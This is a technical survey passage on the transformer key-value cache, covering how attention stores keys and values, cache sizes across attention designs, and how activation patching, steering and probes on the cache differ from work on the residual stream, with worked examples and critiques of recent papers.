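# The key-value cache as a place to intervene on and monitor language models

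## What the key-value cache stores and how a model reads it

At every attention layer of a transformer language model, the key-value cache (KV cache) stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token processed so far. Later tokens can access earlier ones only through these vectors. Engineers built the cache to save computation, but researchers have more recently begun to overwrite parts of it to find out where a behaviour comes from, add vectors to it to change what a model does, and read it while the model runs. Whether these methods can work depends on what an entry contains and when the model computes it.

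A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and almost all current language models use this design.

### The residual stream and attention

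A transformer looks up a vector for each token in a table and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model used repeatedly in experiments on the cache, the vector has 4,096 components and passes through 32 layers.

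The model has one residual stream per token position, and most of its components process each position separately. The exception is attention, which Elhage and colleagues describe as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

It does so in a few steps. The layer multiplies each token's residual vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values by those weights. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once:

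Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and dₖ is the number of components in a key. The softmax function exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by the row's total. Dividing by √dₖ offsets the growth of dot products as vectors gain components. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Very large scores would make the softmax's gradients so small that training would barely change its output. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer.

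Editing a cached key has a different effect from editing a cached value. A key affects only the attention weights. Changing it alters the weight on its own token and, because the weights sum to one, the weight on every other token. Changing a value alters what its token contributes to the weighted average but leaves that layer's weights the same.

### Why an entry stays fixed

A model that generates text from left to right must not use tokens that do not exist yet. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight after the softmax is zero. At the first layer, a token's key and value depend on that token and, for the key, its position. The layer's output at that token depends on the token and those before it, so the token's keys and values at all higher layers do too. Adding later text therefore does not change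 any of these keys and values.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Li (2026) tested this in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* by changing a single field in a prompt, such as the status of a customer's order. The keys and values before the field were identical in both versions, but all those after it became invalid because each later token had attended to the one that changed. The same property lets serving software reuse stored entries when a new request starts with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, which is called prefix caching.

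Above the first layer, a cache entry holds what the model computed at that position from the token there and all the tokens before it. If two prompts share a sentence but open differently, their entries for that sentence will therefore differ in these layers.

### Prefill and decoding

Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, explains them with the prompt "Time flies". During prefill, the model processes both tokens in one pass and stores their keys and values at every layer. Its output at the last prompt token gives the probabilities for the next token. If the software picks "fast", decoding starts and the model receives only that new token. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for "fast", compares the query with the stored keys and the new one, averages the values using weights from those comparisons, and adds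 the new key and value to the cache. Without a cache, the model would have to process "Time flies fast" from the beginning, and the repeated work would grow with every token.

Queries do not go into the cache. A query serves to update its own token, and no later token has any use for it.

In Raschka's demonstration, an untrained model of 124 million parameters generated 200 tokens on a desktop processor about five times faster with the cache, and the text was identical. In a layer with full attention, however, each new query must still be compared with every stored key, so the arithmetic and memory traffic per token still grow with the length of the text.

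The end of prefill is a convenient point for experiments because nearly everything the model has computed from the prompt is then in the cache, and the answer has not begun. The exception is the residual stream at the last prompt token. It produces the first token of the answer, so that first token depends on which model processes the last prompt token as well as on the cache. Loos and Eberle (2026) encountered this in *KV-Cache Patching* when they copied caches between two versions of a model. To transfer the entire prompt, they had to run both versions on its final token, one for the cache entry and the other for the prediction.

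### How large the cache is

The size follows from a short product: two tensors (keys and values), times the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the length of each vector, times the bytes per number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model. The configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds vectors of 128 components and a number format of two bytes. That makes

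32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB for each token. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and at that length the cache for a single conversation takes 16 GiB, roughly as much as the model's eight billion weights in the same format.

Storing the residual stream at every layer would take 256 KiB per token, twice as much as the cache, because each of the 32 layers has one vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers (8 KiB). Inference software normally discards each vector as soon as the next layer has used it.

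The cache stores each layer's keys and values but not the residual vector they are projected from, which contains more information. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache is redundant. In six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, recomputing the keys and values reproduced the cached model's output token for token, provided the software always picked the most probable token. Algebra nearly guarantees this result, since both methods apply the same operations to the same inputs. But one layer's cache entry is generally not enough to recover the residual vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's key and value together contain 2,048 numbers per token, computed from 4,096. A classifier that reads one layer of the cache therefore has less information than one that reads the residual stream at the same point.

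The paper's claimed memory saving is harder to accept. Qasim and colleagues compare 136 KB of cache per token in Google's Gemma 3-4B with 5 KB for one residual vector, because they say the single vector serves all 34 layers. But a residual vector gives keys and values by simple multiplication only at its own layer. Computing the vector for the next layer requires running the current layer, including its attention. The algorithm printed in the paper stores a vector for each layer, which takes 170 KB per token (34 vectors of 5 KB), more than the cache it replaces.

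### Position: why keys and values age differently

The dot product of a query and a key says nothing about how far apart two tokens are. Most current models supply that information through rotary position embedding (RoPE). It takes the components of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, fast for some pairs and slowly for others. With h for the normalised residual vector at position j, the cache receives

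key = Rⱼ W_K h and value = W_V h,

where W_K and W_V are the learned matrices and Rⱼ is the rotation for position j. The query at position p carries the rotation Rₚ. In their dot product the two rotations combine into one that depends only on j − p, the distance between the tokens.

The stored key is rotated to encode its token's position, but the stored value is not rotated. Moving an entry from position 500 to position 900 therefore requires rotating the key by another 400 steps and leaving the value unchanged. Li uses this to splice the cached entries of a prewritten block of instructions into new contexts. However, the rotation corrects only the position. The key and value still reflect the text that the token attended to when the model first processed it.

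According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses no position embedding in any layer, so its stored keys need no such correction.

### What other attention designs keep

Llama's cache takes 128 KiB rather than 512 KiB because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head, four to one in this case. In the original multi-head design, each of the 32 heads would have its own keys and values. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 model entries, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, including Google's Gemma 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Only four still use classic multi-head attention. When heads are shared, an edit to one cached key-value head affects every query head in its group.

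Multi-head latent attention shrinks each cache entry. The layer stores one short vector per token, called the latent, and derives the keys and values of all heads from it when it reads the cache. Mistral Large 4 and GLM-5.4 use this design, as do 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3. Because values are not stored separately, an edit to the latent changes keys and values together. The design usually keeps the rotated, position-dependent part of the key separate from the latent, so moving an entry to another position requires adjusting only that part.

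Sliding-window attention limits a layer to a window of recent tokens, so the layer needs to keep cache entries only for those tokens. Models combine these local layers with global layers that cover the whole text. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* reports that Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one and a window of 1,024 tokens, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a window of 128. Gemma 4 and Ergo combine sliding windows with grouped queries. Only the global layers still hold entries for a passage far back in a long conversation, so an intervention on that passage can act in fewer layers.

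A sparse attention layer keeps all its cache entries but reads only a few of them for each query. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor to K3, has a learned indexer in 24 layers that selects at most 2,048 positions for each query. The other entries stay in memory, and the indexer may select them at the next step. An altered entry has no direct effect on the current token if the indexer doesn't select it, however large the alteration.

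Among models that still keep entries for the text, DeepSeek's recent ones differ most from the textbook design. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one vector by a learned weighted sum, and uses that vector as both key and value. RoPE rotates the vector's last 64 components, so in this model it also changes what the layer reads as a value. To compensate, the model applies an opposite rotation to the attention output, so that the output depends on relative distance. The model also keeps unmerged entries for a short window of the most recent tokens.

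*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds sharing between layers. Only four of the model's 40 layers write entries that span the whole text, and most of the others reuse them. This sharing and a four-bit number format reduce the global cache to 890 bytes per token, about 1/147 of Llama's. A researcher who overwrites the entries of one of these four layers therefore intervenes on many layers at once. The comparison with the residual stream is also less simple, because this model has four parallel residual streams per token, while Llama has one.

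Linear attention gives up entries per token altogether. The layer keeps a matrix of fixed size, the recurrent state, and updates it as each token arrives. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the procedure for Kimi Delta Attention, a widely used version. The layer lets the old contents decay, at a separate rate for each row of the matrix. It looks up the value that the state currently associates with the new token's key, compares it with the token's actual value, and writes the difference back. In symbols, with S for the state, D for the decay, and β for a learned step size:

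S′ = D Sₜ₋₁ and Sₜ = S′ + β kₜ (vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The model then reads the updated state by multiplying its transpose by the token's query, Sₜᵀqₜ. In the models that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares, the state has 16 heads of 128 × 128 numbers, or 262,144 per layer, regardless of the text's length. Llama's key-value cache reaches that size per layer after 128 tokens.

A linear-attention layer overwrites its state in place, as the developers of the serving software SGLang note, whereas entries in a key-value cache stay unchanged once written. After ten thousand tokens, no part of the state belongs specifically to token 500. Researchers can copy the whole state from one run into another, but it has no per-token entries to remove or replace. Linear attention is no longer rare. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses it in 69 of its 93 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B also mixes it with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5-4B,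 one of the three models that Loos and Eberle tested, uses it in 24 of its 32 attention layers. Findings about individual cached tokens apply to these models only in the minority of layers that still cache each token separately.

### What people do with the cache, and why they choose it

Patching means replacing a model's internal states in one run with those from another and measuring how the output changes. Steering means adding a vector, usually the mean difference between the states for two sets of examples, to shift the model's behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text or the coming answer from the model's internal states. A monitor is any check that runs alongside a deployed model and flags unwanted output or behaviour. It may use a probe or only the text.

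Researchers developed most of these techniques on the residual stream, which remains the richer source for pure analysis. The cache has practical advantages because it persists, whereas a residual vector is gone once the next layer has run. Li likewise describes cached keys and values as activations that a serving system already stores. A steering vector usually has to be added to the residual stream again at each decoding step, while a change to a cached entry stays in place for every later token that attends to it.

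Operators also have easy access to the cache, because it is in the memory of the machine answering the request and their software already moves it. DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding as separate services, so it has to send the cache from one to the other. It keeps the global entries of V4.1-Flash on solid-state drives or in ordinary server memory for at least 72 hours, in case a user returns to the same conversation. It keeps the short-window entries for only minutes, in a pool that takes up a tenth of each server's main memory. Other systems delete entries rated as unimportant, which is called eviction. An operator who wants to inspect or alter a cache can often do it during one of these transfers, without changing the code that runs the model.

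Production systems sometimes rebuild parts of the cache only approximately. When the software serving V4.1-Flash finds a conversation's global entries but not its window entries, it rebuilds the missing ones from only the last 128 tokens, although an exact reconstruction would need many more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the entries computed for any new text then depend on where the reused part ended, but that answer quality hardly drops. A probe that reads those entries may still get slightly different values for the same conversation on different days.

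## How patching the cache differs from patching the residual stream

Cache patching follows a protocol first developed for other parts of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one chosen state with its value from the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", that state contains at least some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

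Zhang and Nanda measure how large a part with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference, LD, is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean preference scores 1. The score can fall below 0 if a patch pushes LD the wrong way, or exceed 1 if it overshoots. For behaviour that takes more than one token to show, such as refusing a request, the rate of the behaviour can replace LD in the formula.

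Patching can only locate states that process the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching in states from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language.

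Patching can run in two directions. Denoising copies clean states into the corrupted run to test whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted states into the clean run to test whether the model relies on the states that were replaced. The two can give different results. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A works and corrupting A has no effect. Real models have partial backups of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 0.7 of the removed effect, so noising made the original component look less important than it was. Loos and Eberle's experiments with two versions of a model use both directions for this reason.

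### When the two sites give the same result

Layer ℓ computes the key and value at position j from a single vector, the normalised residual h(ℓ, j) that enters its attention. A token at a later position p enters the first layer with only its own vector. Attention adds a weighted average of first-layer values, and the rest of the layer uses position p alone. The vector that enters the second layer therefore depends on the token at p and on the first-layer keys and values of earlier positions. The same step repeats at every layer, so the model's output at p depends only on the token at p and on the keys and values of earlier positions at all layers.

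An experimenter can therefore change what position j contributes to later tokens only by changing its keys and values. If she replaces h(ℓ, j) at the input of every attention layer with the vector from a source run, each layer computes the source run's key and value for that position. Copying those keys and values directly into the cache gives later tokens the same inputs, and therefore the same outputs.

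The argument holds only if every layer uses ordinary attention, because in a linear-attention layer earlier positions act through the recurrent state, which has no entries to swap. The argument also covers only the effect on later tokens. Patching the residual stream at the last prompt token directly changes the first token of the answer, whereas patching the cache entry at the same position affects only the answer tokens after the first.

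Recomputed keys must also carry the same rotation as the cached ones. When Qasim and colleagues rebuilt keys and values from residual vectors, the values matched at every layer of every model, but the keys did not match in the 29 sliding-window layers of Gemma 3-4B. The paper attributes this mismatch to positions being counted from the start of the window.

Patching a single layer of the residual stream can also transfer a whole answer if the patch covers every position. Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language spoken in France. They then replaced all the residual vectors at one layer of the France run with those from the Australia run. The model answered "Canberra" whichever of the 30 layers they patched, with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australia run.

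This holds only for the next token. The layers below the patch have already written entries for the question about France. When the model processes "Canberra", it starts again from the first layer and reads those entries. To make the whole continuation follow the source run, the experimenter must replace the lower layers' cache entries too.

### One layer at one position

If an experimenter overwrites the residual vector entering layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B at one position, the change passes up the residual stream and alters that position's keys and values in layers 10 to 32. Overwriting only the position's layer-10 cache entry leaves its entries in the 22 layers above unchanged.

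A one-layer cache patch is therefore close to what Heimersheim and Nanda call path patching. Unlike an ordinary patch, which affects every downstream component, a path patch affects a single connection. Here, that connection runs from one position to later tokens through one layer's attention.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) traced one change through both the residual stream and the cache. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. While the model processed the last token before the number, they raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 (of 36, numbered from 0), and the answer changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with the token 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that token, so only the cache could carry the change to the second digit.

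The neuron comes after attention in layer 29, so the edit changed that position's cache entries only in layers 30 to 35. Swapping the entries in all six layers between the edited and unedited runs made each run produce exactly the other's probabilities and text, as the equivalence argument implies. In swaps of two layers at a time, layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the shift in the model's preference between 7 and 5.

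Swapping the entries shifted the model's preference for 7 over 5 by nearly the same amount in both directions, but changed the answer in only one. Huang and Liu measured this preference as the log of the ratio of the probability of 7 to that of 5, which was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. Copying the edited entries of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered it to 0.104, and the answer stayed 17. The reverse swap raised it from −0.030 to 0.257 and restored 17. The difference arose because the edited run started much closer to zero, where 7 and 5 are equally likely. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model relied on these entries for the answer 15 but that they were not sufficient to produce it. A graded measure such as the logit difference avoids this mistake.

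The case shows how a change can propagate, but it is weak evidence of how often such an edit changes an answer. Huang and Liu chose the prompt because it was the only one of 18 on which an edit changed the preferred number. The model's initial preference for 17 over 15 on this prompt was 0.39 on the same kind of log scale, compared with a median of 19.8.

They also tested patches of different sizes between conversations in which the model had seen different earlier numbers. Swapping the single neuron's activation closed about 0.1% of the gap between the two distributions of answers. Swapping the cached keys and values of the earlier number at all layers closed at least three quarters of the gap, though that test used other prompts and fixed the first digit. So a neuron can steer the answer well when its activation is pushed but account for almost none of the difference that arises naturally.

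### Patching during prefill and after it

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and an experimenter patches the cache at position 20. If she patches it during prefill, the model processes tokens 21 to 100 using the patched entries, so the entries for those tokens also change above the first layer. If she patches it after prefill, tokens 21 to 100 keep the entries the model computed from the original text. The answer then draws on new entries at position 20 and outdated ones after it, which matters a lot if those later entries already contain the model's conclusions.

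A patch during prefill measures the total effect of the position, including its effects through later prompt tokens. A patch after prefill measures the direct effect on the answer tokens, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Both measurements are valid, but the difference between them is easy to mistake for a difference between the cache and the residual stream, because experimenters usually patch the residual stream during prefill and the cache once it is complete. A fair comparison needs the same timing for both.

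A residual patch at a decoding step comes even later and leaves every earlier cache entry unchanged. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) tried such a patch while comparing generation with and without a cache. The two procedures are mathematically the same but add numbers in a different order, so rounding makes their results diverge. They copied residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached one at the first decoding step. Even when they patched all layers at once, the uncached run moved slightly away from the cached one, with a mean recovery between −2.6% and −5.3% in the three models.

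Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that the cause of the drift lies in the cache, but their patch is weak evidence for that. A run without a cache recomputes every state at the next step, so the patch could influence later steps only through the token it helped select.

### Why the effects of keys and values do not add up

An example with one attention head and two earlier tokens shows what patching keys and values separately measures. The query is 1, the keys are 0 and ln 3, and the values are 0 and 4. The vectors have one component, so the attention scores need no scaling. The scores are 0 and ln 3, and their exponentials are 1 and 3, so the attention weights are 1/4 and 3/4. The output is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 4 = 3. The table shows what happens when the second token's key changes to 0, its value to 8, or both.

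| Second key | Second value | Weight on second token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| ln 3 | 8 | 3/4 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |

The new value alone adds 3 and the new key alone subtracts 1. If the effects were additive, changing both would give 5, but it gives 4. Because the first value is 0, the output is the weight w on the second token times that token's value v, and a change in both produces

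w Δv + v Δw + Δw Δv = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

Neither patch alone produces the last term. This term also makes the key's apparent effect depend on what the experimenter has already changed. The new key lowers the output by 1 when the value is 4 and by 2 when the value is 8.

A residual patch normally changes the key and the value together, since the layer computes both from the same vector. In this example it would show only the change from 3 to 4. To see that a loss of attention partly offset a larger gain in content, an experimenter needs three runs with a patched cache: the key alone, the value alone, and both.

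The interaction term is small when either change is small. In Huang and Liu's experiment, the values of layers 32 and 33 carried about 54% of the effect and the keys about 14%, which add up to the 68% they found for keys and values together. Editing one neuron probably changed the entries too little for the interaction term to matter. The effects of larger patches are less likely to add up this way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper on misleading interventions, cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interaction effects grow with the distance between the clean and patched states.

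The separation between keys, which determine where later tokens attend, and values, which supply the content they read, is exact only within one layer. Patching a key changes what later tokens read in that layer, and therefore their queries, keys and values in the layers above.

### Controls for a patching experiment

The simplest control is a null patch, in which the experimenter copies a run's own entries back into its cache. Nothing should change, so any difference points to a bug. Huang and Liu ran this test and also swapped entries between the two runs at the position just before their edit, where the runs were identical. Neither swap changed the output.

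A null patch may still produce small differences if the experimenter recomputes the entries instead of copying them. Chodavarapu and Xu compared cached and uncached runs of three models on 600 arithmetic problems each. With 16-bit numbers, about 1% of tokens differed, and with 32-bit numbers none did. An effect of that size in a 16-bit experiment could therefore be rounding. (The paper's main figures look unreliable. They show different text in all 31,500 comparisons and gaps between the probability distributions about a hundred times larger than in this test, whereas Qasim and colleagues obtained identical 30-token outputs in six models.)

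A second control patches the same number of entries at randomly chosen positions. If this works as well as patching the original positions, the experiment has shown only that the model is sensitive to disturbance. The control must also disturb the model by a similar amount. Huang and Liu compared an attention head that appeared to transmit the change with another head that had almost no effect, but patching the second head changed the internal state only 4.4% as much. They therefore do not treat the comparison as proof that the first head is special. *DecodeShare* (2026), which intervenes on cached states during decoding, pairs each intervention with controls matched in size.

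An experimenter should also read the patched model's output, because a patch can remove a behaviour by breaking the model. Someone who scored only the behaviour would mistake this for evidence that the behaviour relied on what was patched. Loos and Eberle checked all completions for repetition loops. In one of their twelve tasks, turning English requests into structured data, replacing a fine-tuned model's entire cache with the base model's caused such loops in 17% to 41% of the answers.

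#### Directions that only seem to carry a feature

Researchers often replace only a state's component along one direction, rather than the whole state, to try to find the direction in which the model represents a particular fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't use that direction. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore x, and only the third unit contributes to it.

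Suppose a run with x = 1 is patched with a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

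Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model had to supply the recipient's name to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They used optimisation to find a direction inside the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP state, which contains the direction, raised it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. If the direction had been genuine, the rest should have worked about as well, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed a comparable check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Wu and colleagues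 dispute how common the illusion is in practice.

Replacing a complete cache entry avoids this problem because no part of the old entry is left to combine with the new one. Patching along a direction within a key can still run into it. If part of the direction is perpendicular to every query the model normally forms, that part never affects a score, like the first unit in the toy network. The same test of removing that part and checking whether the patch still works applies here.

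#### States that no text would produce

Mixing parts of two natural states can give a state that the model never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for patches of single coordinates. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside, but taking one coordinate from each can give (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre. Cache patches can mix states in many ways, such as pairing a key from one run with a value from another, or putting layer 12 from one prompt between layers 11 and 13 from a different one.

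Zhang and Nanda compared ways of corrupting a prompt. In GPT-2 XL, when they added random noise to the vectors of the important words, the patching effect in the middle layers peaked two to five times as high as when they swapped those words for similar ones. They suspect that noise puts the model into unfamiliar states and disrupts its usual mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words.

The library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to detect such states. It records the mean and spread of normal activations and measures how far a patched state lies from them, allowing for the usual variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). It flags distances above 2, then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise. In a normal distribution with 128 dimensions, the size of one key in many models, a typical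 point lies at a distance of about 11 from the mean, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. The second threshold is also a problem, because a patch to the true cause of a behaviour should have a large effect and would therefore be labelled pernicious if flagged.

### Similarity is a poor measure of a good patch

In *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested whether a patched cache can be judged by how closely it resembles the one the target model would have computed. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers, and 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They measured how often the model's first eight tokens contained the correct answer. The model scored 0.665 with its own cache of the full passage, compared with a baseline of 0.180 when the answer was blanked out of the passage.

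In the main experiment they kept most of the full-passage cache exact and corrupted the rest, starting from the first layer and moving upwards. They either used random noise or replaced each key with its nearest neighbour among 6,000 keys that the same model had computed on other passages. Both kinds of corruption were set to an average cosine similarity of 0.822 with the original keys, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

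| Layers corrupted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.665 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Genuine keys from other passages | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.745 | 0.615 | 0.300 | 0.000 |

Adding noise to one of the 28 layers cut the score from 0.665 to 0.030, well below the model's score when its passage lacked the answer. Adding noise to more layers barely lowered it further. Using genuine keys instead left the score largely intact when several layers were changed, and it reached zero only when all 28 were changed.

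Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax, in which keys compete for attention. A small shift in the keys can change which token gets the most attention, and later layers then process the wrong information normally. Their comparison of keys and values fits this explanation. When they replaced 13 of 256 coordinates in a blanked-passage cache with noise, the score dropped from 0.180 to 0.018 if the coordinates were in keys and only to 0.175 if they were in values. This is compatible with Huang and Liu's result that values carried most of one particular change, because random damage to keys can misdirect attention even when two natural runs differ mostly in their values.

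The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than its headline claim, for two reasons. First, the corrupted layers always included the first layer, so the experiment cannot show that any one of the 28 layers is equally critical. In a small follow-up on the blanked passages, destroying either of the first two layers gave 0.000, while destroying layer 14 gave 0.155, close to the undamaged 0.180. Second, the two corruptions may be unevenly matched. A first-layer key depends only on its token and position, so the nearest genuine key in that layer may come from the same word and lie much closer than the average of 0.822, while the noise was not similarly closer there.

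In a second comparison in the paper, noise that left the blanked-passage cache at a cosine of 0.995 gave a score of 0.005. Replacing that cache with the model's own cache of the full passage gave 0.445, at a slightly lower cosine of 0.9949. Some of this more dramatic gap reflects information rather than damage, because only the second cache contained the answer. Still, the comparison shows that two changes of almost the same size can have opposite effects, and that cosine similarity doesn't distinguish a change that wipes out the model's use of the passage from one that supplies the missing fact.

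This means that a high similarity score is no evidence that the target model can use the patched entries. It also makes failures ambiguous, because a patch with no recovery may mean that the source entries lack the information or that the target model cannot use them in their new context. An experimenter can distinguish the two by patching in a source known to contain the answer. If that also fails, the patch itself is at fault. Deng and colleagues add a control that patches in a cache from an unrelated passage, which catches methods that score well without using the source's content.

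It is not yet clear whether the residual stream tolerates more error than the cache. In preliminary runs by Deng and colleagues, the model could still use shared residual vectors at a cosine of about 0.90, whereas noised caches had failed by 0.995, but the two sets of runs used different procedures and baselines. The paper suggests that residual vectors do better because the model reads them before any softmax. That explanation is incomplete for earlier positions, because a residual vector there affects later tokens only through keys and values, which are subject to the same softmax. A more likely reason is that each layer's key and value matrices discard many directions of the residual stream, so part of any error never enters the cache at that layer.

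The table compares the main choices. Costs assume a standard transformer whose serving software already keeps the cache.

| What the experimenter patches | What it can isolate | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | Everything the position has computed up to that depth, including its effect on its own next token | Access to the forward pass; recomputing the layers above and all later tokens | Whether the effect runs through keys or values, and which of the higher layers transmits it |
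| Cache entries at all layers of a position | The position's whole direct influence on later tokens | Copying stored tensors; rotating keys if the position changes | The current token's own query and residual vector; later prompt tokens stay stale unless the model recomputes them |
| Cache entry at one layer | What later tokens read from the position at that layer | A separate run for each layer | Effects that several layers carry jointly or back up for one another |
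| Keys only or values only | Changes in attention weights or in content, within one layer | Three patched runs, because the joint effect needs its own | Effects on routing and content in higher layers; the mixed pairs may match no real text |
| One direction within a state | A single candidate feature | A search for the direction and a test of its inactive part | Whether the model normally uses that direction |

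## Where a model stores conclusions drawn from its prompt

When an experimenter edits a cached entry after prefill, the entries for later tokens still reflect the original text. In prompts where a rule and a changeable fact together determine an action, Li found that those later entries accounted for nearly all of the decision, and the entries for the fact itself for almost none. Earlier work had also found information stored at tokens other than the ones it came from, although in other tasks it stays at the original tokens.

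### Earlier experiments on information flow

One way to trace information is to block attention between chosen positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention from the last token to the subject, "Beats Music", by setting the attention scores to minus infinity in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

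By then the subject's last token has gained a lot of information. When Geva and colleagues translated its residual vector into vocabulary words, close to half of the top 50 were associated with the subject. Cache entries computed from such vectors can therefore hold facts that the prompt never mentions. Geva and colleagues attribute the added information mainly to the early MLP layers, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models.

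Information also collects on words and punctuation with little content of their own. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts that show a few example texts, each followed by a label such as "Positive". Cutting the labels off from the preceding text changed the model's predictions most when done in the first five layers. The same cut in the last five layers, or on random other words, had little effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that removing the direction that encodes sentiment eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas accounted for nearly half of that loss.

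Punctuation matters more in some models than in others. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting minor tokens such as commas and articles lowered benchmark scores, even when all the deleted tokens were irrelevant. But *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found punctuation necessary and sufficient for performance in several layers of GPT-2, far less so in DeepSeek, and not at all in Gemma.

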